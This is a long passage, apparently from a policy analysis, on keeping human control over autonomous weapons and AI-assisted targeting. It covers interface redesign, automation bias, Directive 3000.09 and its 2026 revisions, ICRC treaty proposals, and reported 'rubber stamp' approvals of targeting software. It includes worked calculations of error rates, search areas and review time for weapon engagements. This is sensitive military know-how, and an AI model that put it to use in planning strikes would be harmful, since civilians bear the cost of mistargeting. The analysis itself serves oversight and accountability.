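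Supporters of redesign can point out that Vincennes had the Navy's highest ratings for personnel and training when it was ordered to deploy. Hawley could reply that the ship left in a hurry and so missed two exercises meant to prepare ships for the region. The investigation's two main design proposals, showing altitude on the large screens and making the listening zone follow the selected track, would have helped either way.

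### Changing what the operator does

The first remedy is to give the operator work that matters even when nothing is going wrong. In the ship's air-defence example, the console could hide the machine's label on one distant track in ten until the operator had entered their own. The operator would keep practising identification, and any disagreement with the machine would be a reason to check the track again. This suits slow, distant traffic but would be reckless with a missile 50 seconds from the ship.

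Practice targets could also fill quiet hours. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), a summary of a NATO group's work on uncrewed vehicles, describes a Dutch training system for fighters that puts invented targets on the real displays. Each one carries a small "v" for "virtual", because a real response to an imaginary threat would be dangerous. The operator can therefore see that the target is a drill, so the method should improve skill more than vigilance.

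A second remedy is to adjust autonomy in steps. Draper and colleagues consider high levels of automation suitable for rigid tasks but not for command decisions in changing conditions, because programmers fix the rules in advance and cannot foresee every situation. Aegis already has intermediate steps. In one setting it identifies threats and leaves the crew to engage them, while in another it fires at threats that meet set criteria unless somebody stops it. A crew could reserve automatic fire for very fast tracks coming from the open sea and approve every launch near an airway.

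Too many steps would leave a crew with more modes than it could remember under attack. Three functions that a crew can switch on or off separately give eight combinations, or 64 if the crew can set them differently in two sectors. A designer could offer three or four named settings instead, and training could cover every change between them.

The display then has to show which setting applies and the machine's level of confidence. For each sector, it could state who identifies tracks, who fires, and what will happen if the operator does nothing. It could set out the evidence for and against a "hostile" label instead of showing only the label. For Flight 655, it would have shown a single military reply on one side, and a steady civilian code, a steady climb and a position inside an airway on the other. An operator could take this in faster than by searching several screens. A confidence score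 alone would be less useful, since a neural network can give a wrong answer a very high score.

Requests for human input direct the operator's attention to the doubtful cases. Suppose the system from the earlier calculation, which makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, refers its 500 least certain decisions to the operator. If 30 of the errors are among them and the operator catches 90% of those, the operator stops 27. Checking 500 decisions at random would stop about two. The operator would also find an error in roughly one request out of 17, often enough to make looking worthwhile. But the system would not refer the other 20 errors, and an operator who gets used to being asked may stop looking at anything else.

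Requests to the operator must also require some thought. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and ignored several alerts telling him to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and to suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update. A hand on the wheel does not show that the driver is paying attention. Asking a weapon operator "Is this track climbing or descending?" would reveal more about their attention than asking them to press a button every ten minutes.

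Some transfers of control will still be necessary, and they take time. In the earlier engagement, the system labels a missile 15 seconds after detection and must launch within the next 15. If it hands the decision back at that point and the operator needs ten seconds to grasp the situation, five seconds are left for a check that takes eight. The system should therefore hand over early, between engagements or one sector at a time. It should display what has failed, which tracks are urgent and what it will keep doing, and it should wait for the operator to confirm before giving up control. If nobody confirms, it needs a fallback the commander has chosen in advance.

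Remote operators have an extra difficulty because limited sensors and a narrow radio link show them only part of the scene. Draper and colleagues warn of this "keyhole perspective". Someone who takes over a distant drone may have full control of the aircraft but very little idea of what is around it.

### Explanations and transparency

An explanation gives the reasons for a result, such as the features of a track that led to the label "hostile". Transparency is broader than explanation. Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* lists what human and machine teammates need to know about each other, including goals, assigned tasks, plans, current status, ability to do the work and likely next actions. These needs determine what the interface has to show. On Gettysburg, the watch team did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, so a plain statement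 of the system's ability to do its job might have been more useful than any explanation of its reasoning.

Puscas describes dashboards that show part of an AI's process or its conclusions. She thinks such efforts are important but warns that they make the interaction more complex, which can itself compromise human control. The extra information also takes time to read, and an operator with 15 seconds to judge a label cannot spend ten of them on it.

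Explanations can also make people trust a system more than they should. An explanation usually draws on the same data as the label, so it repeats any errors in that data. For example, a display might read "Hostile: no friendly reply, closing at 300 metres per second". If the identification equipment is broken, the missing reply is not evidence of hostility, but an operator who takes the explanation for a second opinion will still become more confident in the label.

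A test that counts only total mistakes could miss this effect. In a hypothetical trial with 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, operators without explanations reject 90 of the correct labels and approve 40 of the wrong ones, making 130 mistakes. With explanations, they reject only 27 correct labels but approve 60 wrong ones, making 87 mistakes. Total mistakes fall by a third, even though operators approve 50% more wrong engagements.

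In the research on hiring tools mentioned earlier, several data points helped people more than one combined score. This suggests that the display should put evidence the operator can check ahead of reasons for agreeing with the machine. For example, a graph of the aircraft's height over the last minute would let an operator see at a glance if the label looked wrong.

### Airbus and Boeing

Redesign does not remove the need for training, as Kahn and colleagues show with the example of Airbus and Boeing airliners. Airbus sets "hard" limits, so the aircraft blocks commands that would damage it or cause a loss of control. Boeing sets "soft" limits, so the aircraft warns the pilot, who can override the limit. Both companies' aircraft have very good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues think either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it well.

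| | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| At the edge of safe flight | The aircraft refuses the command | The aircraft warns, and the pilot can override it |
| What pilots must therefore learn | When the protection drops out and how to fly without it | What each warning means and when to overrule it |
| What went wrong | Air France 447, 2009 | Lion Air 610, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 |

Automation normally prevents stalls in Airbus aircraft, so the crew of Air France 447 faced a condition they had seldom met, while also dealing with many alerts at once. Some analysts worried that pilots had become too dependent on this protection.

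Boeing's trouble with the 737 Max came from new software called MCAS, which was meant to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained it to them properly. The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes killed 346 people. US accident investigators found that the pilots had not reacted to the software as Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard.

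A weapon designer faces a similar choice. A hard limit might prevent a ship from firing missiles into an airway, so its crew would have to learn what to do if an enemy missile came down that airway. With a soft limit, the console would warn the crew but let them fire, so they would need to practice deciding when to ignore the warning. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cost of training pilots on both makers' aircraft may help explain why some airlines fly only one type. A navy that used hard limits on some ships and soft limits on others would have to retrain sailors who moved between them. Otherwise, those sailors might expect a console to block a shot when it would only display a warning.

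### What redesign leaves to training

Critics can object that a simple interface hides complexity that the operator must still understand. MCAS is their best example, since it worked in the background until pilots had to deal with it. Puscas also expects interfaces and training requirements to become more complex as weapons gain autonomy, which is a reason to doubt that a simpler interface will shorten training.

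The objection is sound, but it applies to some simplifications more than others. Making the listening zone on Vincennes follow the selected aircraft would have removed a chore without depriving the operator of any information. The operator would still need to know that a reply can come from a second aircraft close to the first. An arrow that means "climbing" saves time, but if the software averages height over 20 seconds, the arrow will still point up for a while after the aircraft starts to dive. Designers can safely hide the arithmetic behind the arrow, but they must not hide the delay, which the crew has to learn about before going on watch.

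Even on a well-designed console, crews need to practise taking over under time pressure and with incomplete information, until they can do it in the time the design allows. They need to learn what each setting does, especially what happens if they do nothing. They also need to practise judging the system's labels amid noise and fear, with airliners among the attackers, because no display can remove the expectation that the next track will be an enemy. The course can spend less time on memorising switch sequences and telling crews to stay alert.

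Training can also reveal flaws in the design. Developers could put ordinary crews through the planned course and then through simulated engagements before the design is final. If one operator in 20 confuses height with range, that person may need more practice, but if eight do, the developers should change the display.

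## The view that human judgement belongs before the engagement

A better console does not help an operator who has lost contact with the weapon or has no time to use the controls. Some officials and analysts, including Horowitz, therefore think the important human judgement happens earlier, when people test a weapon, set its limits and authorise a mission. On this view, commanders and their planners need training at least as much as operators do, because their last decision about a strike may come an hour before it happens.

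### The case for deciding in advance

In the air-defence example, four missiles arriving together left the operator less than four seconds to check each label. More operators would help only up to a point. At eight seconds a check, one person can make seven or eight checks a minute. A raid of 60 drones over two minutes would keep four people constantly busy. A raid of 300 in the same time would need 20 people, who would also have to divide the tracks among themselves without missing any. If a commander decides beforehand that the guns may fire at anything small and fast that comes in low from the open sea, that decision covers all 300.

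For weapons that attack, lost communications are a better argument than speed for putting human judgement before the engagement. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and both sides jam the radio links that control them. Defenders have most reason to put jammers around likely targets, so the link is likely to fail just when an operator would have to approve the strike. Suppose the link lasts all the way to the target in 40% of flights. An army that sends 20 drones and requires approval at the end gets eight attacks. To get 20, it must either send 50 drones or let the original 20 attack without that final approval.

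Ukraine let drones finish strikes on their own in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Tan writes that operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. If a drone then lost its signal, it could still correct its course, pick out and rank targets with its onboard vision, and detonate on impact.

Claims that weapons have gone further than this are hard to verify. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The report of ten Ukrainian drones attacking on their own came from a drone developer. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked without a data link in Libya, but Tan notes that the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. These accounts suggest why armies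 want such weapons, but they contain no figures on how often the weapons hit the wrong target.

People who decide in advance can also decide better. A planner with two hours can check airline timetables for flights through the area, read the test results and ask a lawyer. The crew of the Vincennes had seven minutes to decide, under fire. Deciding early also avoids part of the complacency problem, because a commander writing an order is actively working, unlike an operator watching a quiet console.

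The argument from speed is much stronger for defence than for attack, because an attacker usually chooses when to strike. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission on their own. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Tan cites, that an operator still had to make the final decision to engage or abort. An operator can still approve each strike when the communications link holds and the target is not about to fire.

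### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already leans towards judgement in advance, since Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than a human in the loop. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Tan writes that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the wording as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how people use the weapon.

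The Department of Defense gives the phrase some content through a set of duties:

| Area | Main duties in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Training | Certify that operators are trained; review courses periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes |
| Doctrine | Write tactics and procedures for the system; use it only in ways that fit its design, testing and operator training |
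| Interfaces | Make displays understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Testing | Hold realistic trials against an enemy who adapts; look for unexpected behaviour; test changes made after the first operational trials |

The directive requires the services to certify operators, but not the commanders who authorise the weapon's use. Commanders need only have adequate training and apply it. If the commander makes the decisive judgement, the certification requirement covers the wrong people, or at least only half of those it should.

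Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group would "put the paper package together" and leave the decision to the senior reviewers. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

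The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law on notification of such waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Many defensive weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The exemption covers weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against attacks that are very fast or too numerous to handle one by one. These weapons may select only materiel, such as missiles and drones, and not people. Phalanx fits this description well. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The reasoning is that these weapons have a narrow job, close to what they protect, and are watched by someone who can stop them.

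The exempt weapons still have to meet the requirements for testing, training and interfaces. But the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably have qualified for the exemption. For such weapons, the quality of supervision depends on the services' own checks, without the additional higher-level review.

The directive also accepts that some attacks will go wrong. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and states that this does not mean never engaging. Reviewers can judge what is acceptable for a type of weapon, but the commander has to judge what is acceptable at a particular place and time.

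### The changes of 2026

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine anticipates AI that acts while people monitor it, and makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tool they use. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI. The doctrine doesn't supply those guidelines, so an instructor could tell commanders that they are responsible, but not yet what they must do to meet that responsibility.

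The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets a 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the update a rewrite, a stronger word than the memorandum uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Vinh Nguyen, who co-wrote that assessment, wants Congress to put the revised weapons rules into law once they exist.

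The 90 days ended on 3 September. No public report of a new directive seems to have appeared by early December, though the Pentagon could have revised the directive quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the duties in the 2023 version are the best guide to what American commanders must know.

The same memorandum orders an "AI for National Security Curriculum". Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, writes that it will teach staff across the national security agencies about AI's capabilities, limitations and uses. That is a sensible minimum, but a course broad enough for both an intelligence analyst and a brigade commander is unlikely to teach either how large an area a drone should search.

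In a memo of 28 September, summarised by ExecutiveGov, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up the supply of weapons against drones. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. Lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. Hegseth also wrote that buying or delivering a system is not a success unless operators have the training, permissions and staff to use it lawfully and safely. The memo did not change the rules for using these weapons in operations, and many of the weapons it covers are not autonomous.

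A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force.

Delay can lead to deaths when drones are flying over a base, so Hegseth is right to take it into account. But his procedure requires an official who refuses a request to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while the published accounts mention no such step for one who approves. If judgement before the engagement is to replace judgement during it, the people exercising it must be as free to refuse as to approve. It would be fairer to ask for reasons for either decision.

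The timetable is also short. Vincent reports that the new Autonomous Warfare Command should reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. The Army wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems in service by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That fiscal year ends 24 months after the Army issued its guidance, which is less than the minimum of 31 months an Israeli Patriot officer needs to qualify. The Army is also setting up training formations for autonomous systems, and a joint task force will handle operational testing and training. If the same people test the weapons and teach their use, test results could reach commanders faster than they reached Patriot crews.

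### International and British commitments

Other governments have accepted a similar division of work. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states supported the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They pledged to train the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, so that both understand its capabilities and limits, can make judgements that fit the context and are less prone to automation bias. The reference to those who approve its use explicitly covers commanders. The declaration is not legally binding, though, and does not specify a course length, test or pass mark.

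The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean supervision in real time or control through limits people set beforehand. A British government could therefore let weapons select more of their own targets without changing this wording, if it could show that the limits set in advance were good enough. The ministry also expects staff to understand the AI systems they work with, including when not to use them, to a depth that depends on their role.

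### Whether the early checks happen

A commander who relies on testing needs to know that it was done. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service.

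Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. The guidelines, from a 2021 memo, are also only advice, so a project can depart from them without breaking a rule. A careful team should find risks, and the six teams that found some may have looked harder than the other four.

The three "don't know" answers are more worrying for this view. If nobody collects data after a weapon enters service, the commander's understanding of it goes out of date without anyone noticing. The office that helps teach the guidelines is also understaffed. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for it in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO told the Pentagon to fix this, but also said the vacancies were unlikely to be filled.

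### What a commander's course would contain

Commanders would first have to learn to read a test report with a particular mission in mind. An instructor might hand out results from trials in open desert and ask whether they hold for a town in the rain. The right answer will often be that nobody knows, and students would then have to decide whether to ask for more tests, tighten the limits on the weapon's use or choose another weapon.

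Setting those limits involves calculating the expected number of wrong attacks. Suppose a drone searches for military trucks and mistakes 1% of the civilian trucks it examines for military ones. The search area covers 20 square kilometres, with one civilian truck for every two square kilometres, and 12 more drive in every hour. The expected number of wrong attacks is the number of civilian trucks the drone examines multiplied by 0.01.

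| Search area | Time limit | Civilian trucks examined | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² | 2 hours | 34 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 20 km² | 15 minutes | 13 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 5 km² | 15 minutes | 4 | 0.04 | 4% |

The smaller area is a square with sides half as long, so half as many trucks drive into it. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the drone looks at every truck once and that it has munitions left. Real traffic won't fit these assumptions as neatly, but the commander can still cut the risk to about a seventh without changing the software or needing an operator to watch.

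The course would also cover how old the intelligence is, what the weapon does if its link fails, which failures are most likely in the given conditions, and who has the authority to call off the mission. Planners need most of this too, since they draw the search area that the commander approves. Intelligence staff have to learn which facts affect the weapon's search. A pilot may need to know only that there are tanks in the village, but a drone's search may depend on how many there are, how far apart they are and what else nearby looks like a tank.

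Long preparation does not guarantee that planners choose the right target. According to Bloomberg, the new doctrine includes more on preventing civilian harm and appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base, and the strike killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts suggested that software could compare target lists with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Students could practise the same comparison by hand, using lists in which instructors have planted errors.

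Commanders can become complacent as well. A commander who has signed 50 mission plans without a bad result may skim the next for the same reason that an operator may leave a track unopened, and has less chance of finding out about mistakes. If a drone was out of contact when it struck a truck, nobody may learn that the truck was carrying vegetables. The course should therefore include plans that a commander ought to refuse, and examiners could score these decisions as they would an operator's approvals in a simulator.

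Under this view, operators still need training. They have to load the right limits, check that the weapon has accepted them and report anything that contradicts the plan before launch. In supervised defensive systems, they may also be the only people able to stop a wrong engagement.

### When conditions change after launch

Tan describes a case that tests this approach. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person had chosen the formation as a specific group of targets, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that may not have belonged to that formation. Tan thinks that doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgement, and he adds that it is uncertain whether the commander could be held responsible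 for an unlawful attack.

The human's judgement becomes less reliable as the last sighting gets older. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the formation could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If civilian trucks are as common as in the earlier example and a drone mistakes 1% of them for tanks, searching the whole circle would produce between one and two wrong attacks on average. If the last sighting were five minutes old, the circle would cover about 20 square kilometres and the average would fall to 0.1. A late update before the swarm is committed may therefore prevent more wrong attacks than a better algorithm would.

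The directive addresses changes of this kind by requiring weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link to the operator can only end the engagement, and to do that it must recognise that something has changed.

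| Change after launch | Can the weapon recognise it alone? | What the commander can decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit expires | Yes, from its clock | When the attack must end |
| The weapon strays from its area | Usually, unless someone is feeding it false positions | A margin around the area, and a stop if its navigation sources disagree |
| The formation scatters | Only if its designers gave it a test for this | Whether it may pursue single vehicles |
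| Civilians move in | Unreliably | A short time limit, or a live link |
| Soldiers surrender | Very unreliably | Whether to use the weapon against people at all |
| Headquarters cancels the attack | Not without a link | A point on the route where the weapon turns back unless it receives a fresh order |

Unlike the changes near the top, the ones that matter most for civilians cannot be written as numbers, so the commander has to guess how likely such a change is during the flight and shorten the flight until the risk seems tolerable. This works for a missile that takes two minutes to reach a warship in open water, but it works badly for a drone that circles for hours over roads on which people are fleeing. A longer training course for the commander would not make what happens on those roads easier to predict.

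Strict limits also have a drawback in battle. The commander in Tan's example could order the swarm to turn back if the tanks scatter, which would keep the attack within the original decision. Once enemy crews learned this, they would scatter whenever they heard a drone, and the next commander would feel some pressure to let the swarm hunt single tanks.

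## The view that training cannot replace legal limits

People who want legal limits on autonomous weapons think the limits should not depend on who is in command or how well the operators have trained. Without legal limits, a commander could widen a search area that the previous commander kept small. Supporters of legal limits accept that training matters, but they worry that armed forces can keep trained people at the controls while taking away what those people need to control the weapons.

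Suppose a navy certifies an operator to check "hostile" labels. Over the next few years, it gives the operator four times as many tracks and installs new software, and nobody on board can reconstruct how that software reaches its labels. The operator is still certified and still has a veto, but catches fewer errors every year. Nobody has broken a rule, because the certificate only shows what the operator could do in a simulator with time to think. A legal limit on targets, places or durations would apply however busy the operator became.

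Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) make this argument in detail in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They start from the fact that a person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or when, or where. Yet international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks.

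Those duties are hard to meet through a machine. Attackers must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and no sensor can measure either. They must also respond to change, since a house stops being a lawful target once enemy soldiers no longer use it. They must be able to foresee a weapon's effects well enough to limit them.

Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits its target profile is in danger. Others say it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. On the first view, an operator who switches on a drone for two hours needs reasonable certainty about its effects for that whole time, which no training course can provide in a busy town.

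### Three kinds of control

The experts SIPRI and the ICRC convened in 2019 disagreed about whether better technology could remove these difficulties. Some thought more sophisticated weapons would need less control from their users during an attack, while others thought the law requires human judgement whatever the machine can do. Both groups accepted three kinds of practical control, shown here with the ship's air-defence system from the earlier example.

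| Kind of control | What people can do | On the ship | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the weapon's parameters | Limit target types, area, duration and effects; build in fail-safes | Allow automatic fire only at fast, low tracks from the open sea | The weapon cannot tell when a target's legal status has changed |
| Over the environment | Keep civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings | Announce a zone closed to civilian ships and aircraft | Someone may miss the warning, and towns are hard to clear |
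| Through human supervision | Watch, veto, take over or switch off | Veto a launch in the 15 seconds after the label appears | Attention lapses, time runs out or the enemy jams the link |

Boulanin and colleagues consider supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings, and they call operator training fundamental. But they don't consider supervision sufficient on its own. They warn that even staff who have learned how a weapon behaves and what its limits are may show automation bias or lose track of the situation. They base this warning on earlier research, including Hawley's work on Patriot, rather than on a new experiment with trained crews.

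Staffing is another difficulty. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which running robots safely takes one person for each vehicle and one for each payload, plus one safety officer. By that count, 20 drones with one payload each would need 41 people. Few armed forces would buy a swarm that needed so many, since one attraction of autonomy is that it needs fewer people. If they use a smaller crew, they have to compensate for the weaker supervision in some other way.

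An enemy can also prevent supervision by jamming the communications link. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want planners to tighten the other controls whenever one is weak, for example by narrowing the target types and adding a fail-safe for a weapon that may lose contact. They expect most situations to need all three kinds of control. They also hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control measures at the point of use, and so disagree with those who consider the commander's order sufficient.

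Landmines, which supporters of this view describe as perhaps the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons, show what can happen when safety depends entirely on procedures. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies relied on fences and warning signs. These failed to protect civilians, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But several European states have recently left that treaty, so legal limits can also fail when a government feels threatened.

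### What the ICRC and the campaign want

The three kinds of control in the 2020 study could inform binding rules, voluntary standards or advice on good practice, and the study did not call for a treaty. The ICRC now wants binding rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) was written for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The paper calls for two rules that would take decisions away from operators and commanders altogether.

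One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that people set off by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The ban would spare operators of these weapons from having to recognise a surrender on a screen in the seconds before a shot.

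The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The bus is a lawful target only while the army uses it. A tank's status is much less likely to change between activation and attack, so the operator's original judgement stays valid for longer.

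The rule would not prevent simple misidentification, such as mistaking a vegetable truck for a military one. Armed forces would still need limits on the area and duration of use, and operators would still need to know which objects the weapon tends to misidentify.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, urged governments to back negotiations on a new protocol to the convention at its review conference in November. The campaign's case is partly moral. Boulanin and colleagues quote Human Rights Watch, a member, as saying that for many people the thought of machines making life-and-death decisions "shocks the conscience". They also cite Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, who argued that such weapons reduce people to "zeros and ones". Once a weapon is active, only a supervisor with the time and means to intervene can spare a soldier who may lawfully be killed.

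Evidence about training cannot settle this argument. If it is wrong to kill someone without a human deciding to kill that particular person, it is still wrong when the weapon makes no mistakes and its operator is fully trained. People who reject the premise will care more about whether supervised weapons kill fewer civilians than the alternatives do.

### Approval in name only

The best-known evidence that approval can become a formality comes from decision-support software. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts three cases that other news organisations had reported. None describes an autonomous weapon choosing and attacking a target without a person.

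The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that, early in the war in Gaza, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. At a 10% error rate, 100 of every 1,000 proposed targets would be wrong, and reviewers who caught 70% of those errors would still approve 30. The Israeli military has said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack.

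If +972's account is right, it fits this view well, since people were present but changed little. It also fits Hawley's argument that badly prepared people cannot supervise. Reviewers may act as a rubber stamp because they lack skill, because they lack time or because their superiors do not want refusals, and only the lack of skill is a training problem.

CNN reported the second case on 18 September 2026. As Keating retells it, the US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. That belief came from an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one of CNN's sources thought the error had almost started a war.

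CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst had used AI or how the error emerged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming centre at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The case partly supports both sides, because the original analyst let a false report through but the military did not board the ship based on it.

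The third case is the strike on the primary school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war. Keating writes that the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and that outdated data in the targeting system was the likely cause. AI's role is still in dispute. Maven, Palantir's command-and-control software, helped the military strike so many targets that day, but this does not show that an AI model chose the school or that a person failed to question its advice.

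If old data caused the strike, a reviewer who saw only that data could have approved the target even after a careful check. A skilled reviewer might have asked for a recent photograph, if there was time to get one. Palantir has since redesigned Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations, which is the kind of change that supporters of redesign would put first.

All three cases lie at or beyond the edge of what a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover, since people stood between the software and the use of force. Boulanin and colleagues offer a way to connect them by distinguishing four kinds of operator: one who deliberates about every target from the start, one who chooses from the machine's list, one who approves the machine's choice, and one who can only veto it. They argue that choosing from a list or approving a target counts as human control only if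 the person really deliberates. If people rubber-stamp the result, the system may in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

A treaty that adopted this idea would need a way to test whether operators really deliberate, and counting their approvals would not be enough. Inspectors could plant wrong targets among correct ones, as in the simulator test described earlier, but a government would have to let them see how its forces choose targets.

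### A thousand targets in a day

Even a reviewer who wants to deliberate needs time. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One reviewer checking all of them over 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each.

In general, the time for each check is 86,400 × *r* / (*n* × *c*) seconds, where *r* is the number of reviewers at work at any moment, *n* is the number of targets per day and *c* is the number of people who check each target. Three people working successive eight-hour shifts count as one reviewer, so the shifts reduce exhaustion without adding time for each check.

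| Arrangement | Time for each check |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, 1,000 targets | 86 seconds |
| Ten reviewers at once | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| Ten reviewers at once, two checks on each target | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| One reviewer, with 900 targets settled beforehand | 14 minutes 24 seconds for each of the 100 new targets |
| The same, with a one-minute recheck of each old target | 5 minutes 24 seconds for each new target |

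Planning ahead therefore helps as much as hiring nine more reviewers, but only until the old decisions need checking again. If reviewers had worked around the clock, one at a time, for the 30 days before the war, they could have spent 48 minutes on each of the 900 early targets. But some of those decisions would have been a month old when the bombs fell. One minute is enough time to notice that a file has a recent photograph, but probably not enough to study it.

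The 86 seconds are not an estimate of what happened on the first day of the war, because armed forces usually prepare many targets before a planned attack and share the checking among many people. The number of strikes does not show how many people reviewed the targets or when.

The same arithmetic gives the number of reviewers a commander needs. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets a day require 500 hours of work, or 21 reviewers at all times and 63 people in eight-hour shifts. Training that cut the check to 15 minutes without making it less thorough would halve the number of reviewers needed. But a commander could also keep all 63 and approve 2,000 targets a day, so the training would lead to more strikes without making each check more careful. A legal limit on target types would narrow what the software could propose, and a minimum review time would directly prevent commanders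 from using faster checks to approve more targets. The two rules the ICRC proposed in August include no such minimum, though they were drafted for autonomous weapons, not target lists.

### What the Geneva talks produced

Negotiators have treated training as one safeguard among several. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group that runs the talks called on states in its 2023 report to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and to train operators adequately.

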